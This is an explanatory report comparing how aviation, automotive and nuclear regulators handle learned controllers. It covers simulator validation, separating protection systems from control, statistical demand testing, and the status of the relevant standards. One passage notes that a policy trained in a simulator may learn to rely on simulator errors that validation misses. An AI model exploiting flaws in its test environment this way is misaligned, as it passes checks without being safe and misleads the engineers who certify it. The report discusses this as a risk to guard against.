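Uncertainty matters even when the fit is correct. If deceleration varies between 7 and 8 metres per second squared from one road surface to another, braking from 20 metres per second takes between 25.0 and 28.6 metres, not counting the distance covered during the delay. A simulated car that stops 2 metres short of a pedestrian on the best surface would hit them on the worst surface.

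This procedure goes well beyond correlating simulated and real scores, because it also covers where the simulator is valid and what its errors could cause. But it mainly addresses the simulator's use in testing. If the manufacturer also trained the policy in the simulator, the policy may have learned to rely on errors that ordinary validation drives never reveal. Engineers should therefore repeat the validation with the trained policy driving, and preferably run the final simulated tests in a simulator built by a different team.

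### Advice, control and protection in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators first ask what would happen if a system failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide SSG-30 sorts equipment into three safety classes, and the international standard IEC 61226 sorts control and instrument functions into three categories. Systems that shut down the reactor or keep it cool after an accident are at the top. A learned program could have any of three roles:

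| Role | Example | Effect of a failure | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests which pump needs maintenance | A person may act on bad advice | Accuracy, and proof that people can spot errors |
| Control outside the safety systems | Adjusts a valve during normal operation | The plant may drift towards a limit, where protection acts | Reliable operation, and proof that protection works however badly the controller behaves |
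| Protection | Shuts down the reactor | The accident may go ahead | The most rigorous development and testing, usually with a different backup |

A person who reads a program's advice may not be an independent check on it. In a paper for a September 2026 aviation conference, EASA (2026) warns that operators may trust a system's output too much or too little, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. After a year of correct advice, an operator will probably check it less carefully.

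A controller outside the safety systems can also affect safety by causing more emergencies. Suppose the protection system fails in one of every 10,000 emergencies. If the old controller caused an emergency every ten years, an accident would happen once in 100,000 years on average. If a learned controller saves energy but causes an emergency every year, an accident would happen once in 10,000 years with the same protection system. An operator should therefore count how often the protection system acts during a trial, even when no accident follows.

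US law requires nuclear plants to separate protection systems from control systems. Under General Design Criterion 24, if a control system fails, or a part that it shares with the protection system fails, the remaining protection system must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. A learned valve controller would be easier to accept under this rule than a learned shutdown system.

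Protection systems are easier to test statistically than continuous controllers because they only have to work on demand. About 30,000 successful demands in a row support a claim that the chance of failure per demand is no more than one in 10,000. At one test a minute, a rig that feeds simulated sensor signals to the real protection hardware could finish in three weeks, though the simulated emergencies have to resemble real ones. For computer-based safety systems, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks for evidence of high-quality development and for independent checks of the finished product, which can include statistical tests.

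Nuclear regulators also have long experience of relying on simulations, because plant designers cannot stage a full-scale meltdown and must calculate how accidents would unfold. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Regulatory Guide 1.203 recommends listing and ranking the physical phenomena that matter in an accident before choosing the equations, then testing the computer code against experiments that include those phenomena. This is a sensible defence against structural mismatch, because the list may include physics that the simulator lacks, but it depends on experts thinking of the right phenomena. For Olaf and ANYmal, such a list might have included motor heat and actuator delay, respectively.

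In 2024 the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators jointly published a non-binding paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They recommend judging a system by the consequences of its failure and by how much it can do without a person. The US regulator, the NRC, uses a similar scale of autonomy in its AI strategic plan, which starts at programs that offer insight and ends at fully autonomous operation.

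ONR has since published *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard. It lists obstacles to assurance, including behaviour learned from data, unexpected behaviour, and people's tendency to credit AI with understanding. The report is research for the regulator rather than a set of requirements.

### What is binding and what is not

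| Document | Kind | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Voluntary standard that FAA and EASA accept | In use |
| EASA concept paper, 2024 issue | Guidance | Published |
| EASA concept paper, 2026 issue | Proposed guidance | Comments closed in August |
| EASA's AI specifications | Proposal | Responses to comments pending in September |
| FAA roadmap | Plan | Published in 2024 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Voluntary standard | Draft, due 31 December |
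| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary standard | Published |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary standard and specification | Published |
| UN Regulation 185 | Binding in countries that apply it, once in force | Adopted in June |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding law | In force |
| US General Design Criterion 24 | Binding law | In force |
| Three-regulator nuclear paper | Discussion of good practice | Published in 2024 |

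A voluntary standard can matter as much as a law in practice. Manufacturers may propose another way to meet an aviation rule, but they must then persuade the regulator that the alternative is as good. Most would rather use a method the regulator already accepts.

### How the sectors compare

| Question | Aviation | Automated driving | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the controller keep learning in use? | Not in the first approvals | Manufacturers have to manage updates, and significant ones may need new approval | Operators must assess changes first, and some need the regulator's permission |
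| Does simulation count? | Yes, if the manufacturer justifies its use | Yes, with a credibility assessment and physical tests | Yes, for accident analysis with validated codes |
| Is an independent backup necessary? | Depends on the hazard | The vehicle needs a safe fallback, which may be part of the same system | Protection must be separate from control |
| What happens after approval? | Monitoring, data recording and incident reports | In-service monitoring, data recording and reports to authorities | Regular tests, inspections and incident reports |

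A controller that retrains itself every day, as Google's did at two commercial cooling sites, would be hard to get approved in all three sectors, because the evidence for one day's version does not automatically apply to the next. An operator could instead let a copy learn in the background, test it, and install it as a new version. The controller would then adapt more slowly, but this would matter little for a cooling plant that changes over months.

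Nuclear and automotive regulators treat backups differently. A nuclear plant's protection system can shut down the reactor without help from the normal controller. A driverless car has to find somewhere safe to stop, so its fallback must detect the road and steer, and may use the same cameras and computers as normal driving. Approving such a fallback therefore means relying more heavily on the learned parts.

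Monitoring after approval can reveal failures too rare to appear in the trials. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, collects 3.65 million hours in a year. If no failure occurs in that time, the data support an upper limit on the failure rate of about one per 1.2 million hours. A single reactor or tokamak collects at most 8,766 hours a year, so its operator would have to rely much more on tests before approval and on protection that does not depend on the policy.

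### What regulators have approved

There appears to be no public record of a regulator approving a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to control an aircraft, a reactor or a similar system where the network's failure alone could cause a serious accident. The X-62A's learned policies flew as military experiments, with a safety pilot and a separate safety system. Approval to use an aircraft in a test programme does not certify its policy for routine service.

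The nearest precedent in aviation is ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an imminent collision and tells them to climb or descend. The FAA says machine learning produced its weighted risk models. Its designers described encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, solved it, and stored the results in a table. Like a simulation-trained policy, the table depends on the accuracy of the model used to produce it. But the table is fixed, engineers can examine its entries, and a pilot normally carries out the manoeuvre. The FAA has issued an equipment standard for ACAS X, so an optimized decision rule can pass a demanding approval process when it takes a form that can be checked.

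Driverless cars on public roads already use neural networks, at least to recognize objects. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so a driverless taxi service is not evidence that a federal regulator has approved its networks. European authorities approve the automated driving system as a whole, including its fallbacks, so approval does not show that the learned part would be safe by itself.

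NASA recommends that its projects keep AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case. In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals of airborne machine learning by the end of 2025, but EASA's limits would have restricted them to supervised learning below levels A and B. EUROCAE does not expect to finish its report on what reinforcement learning would require until June 2027.
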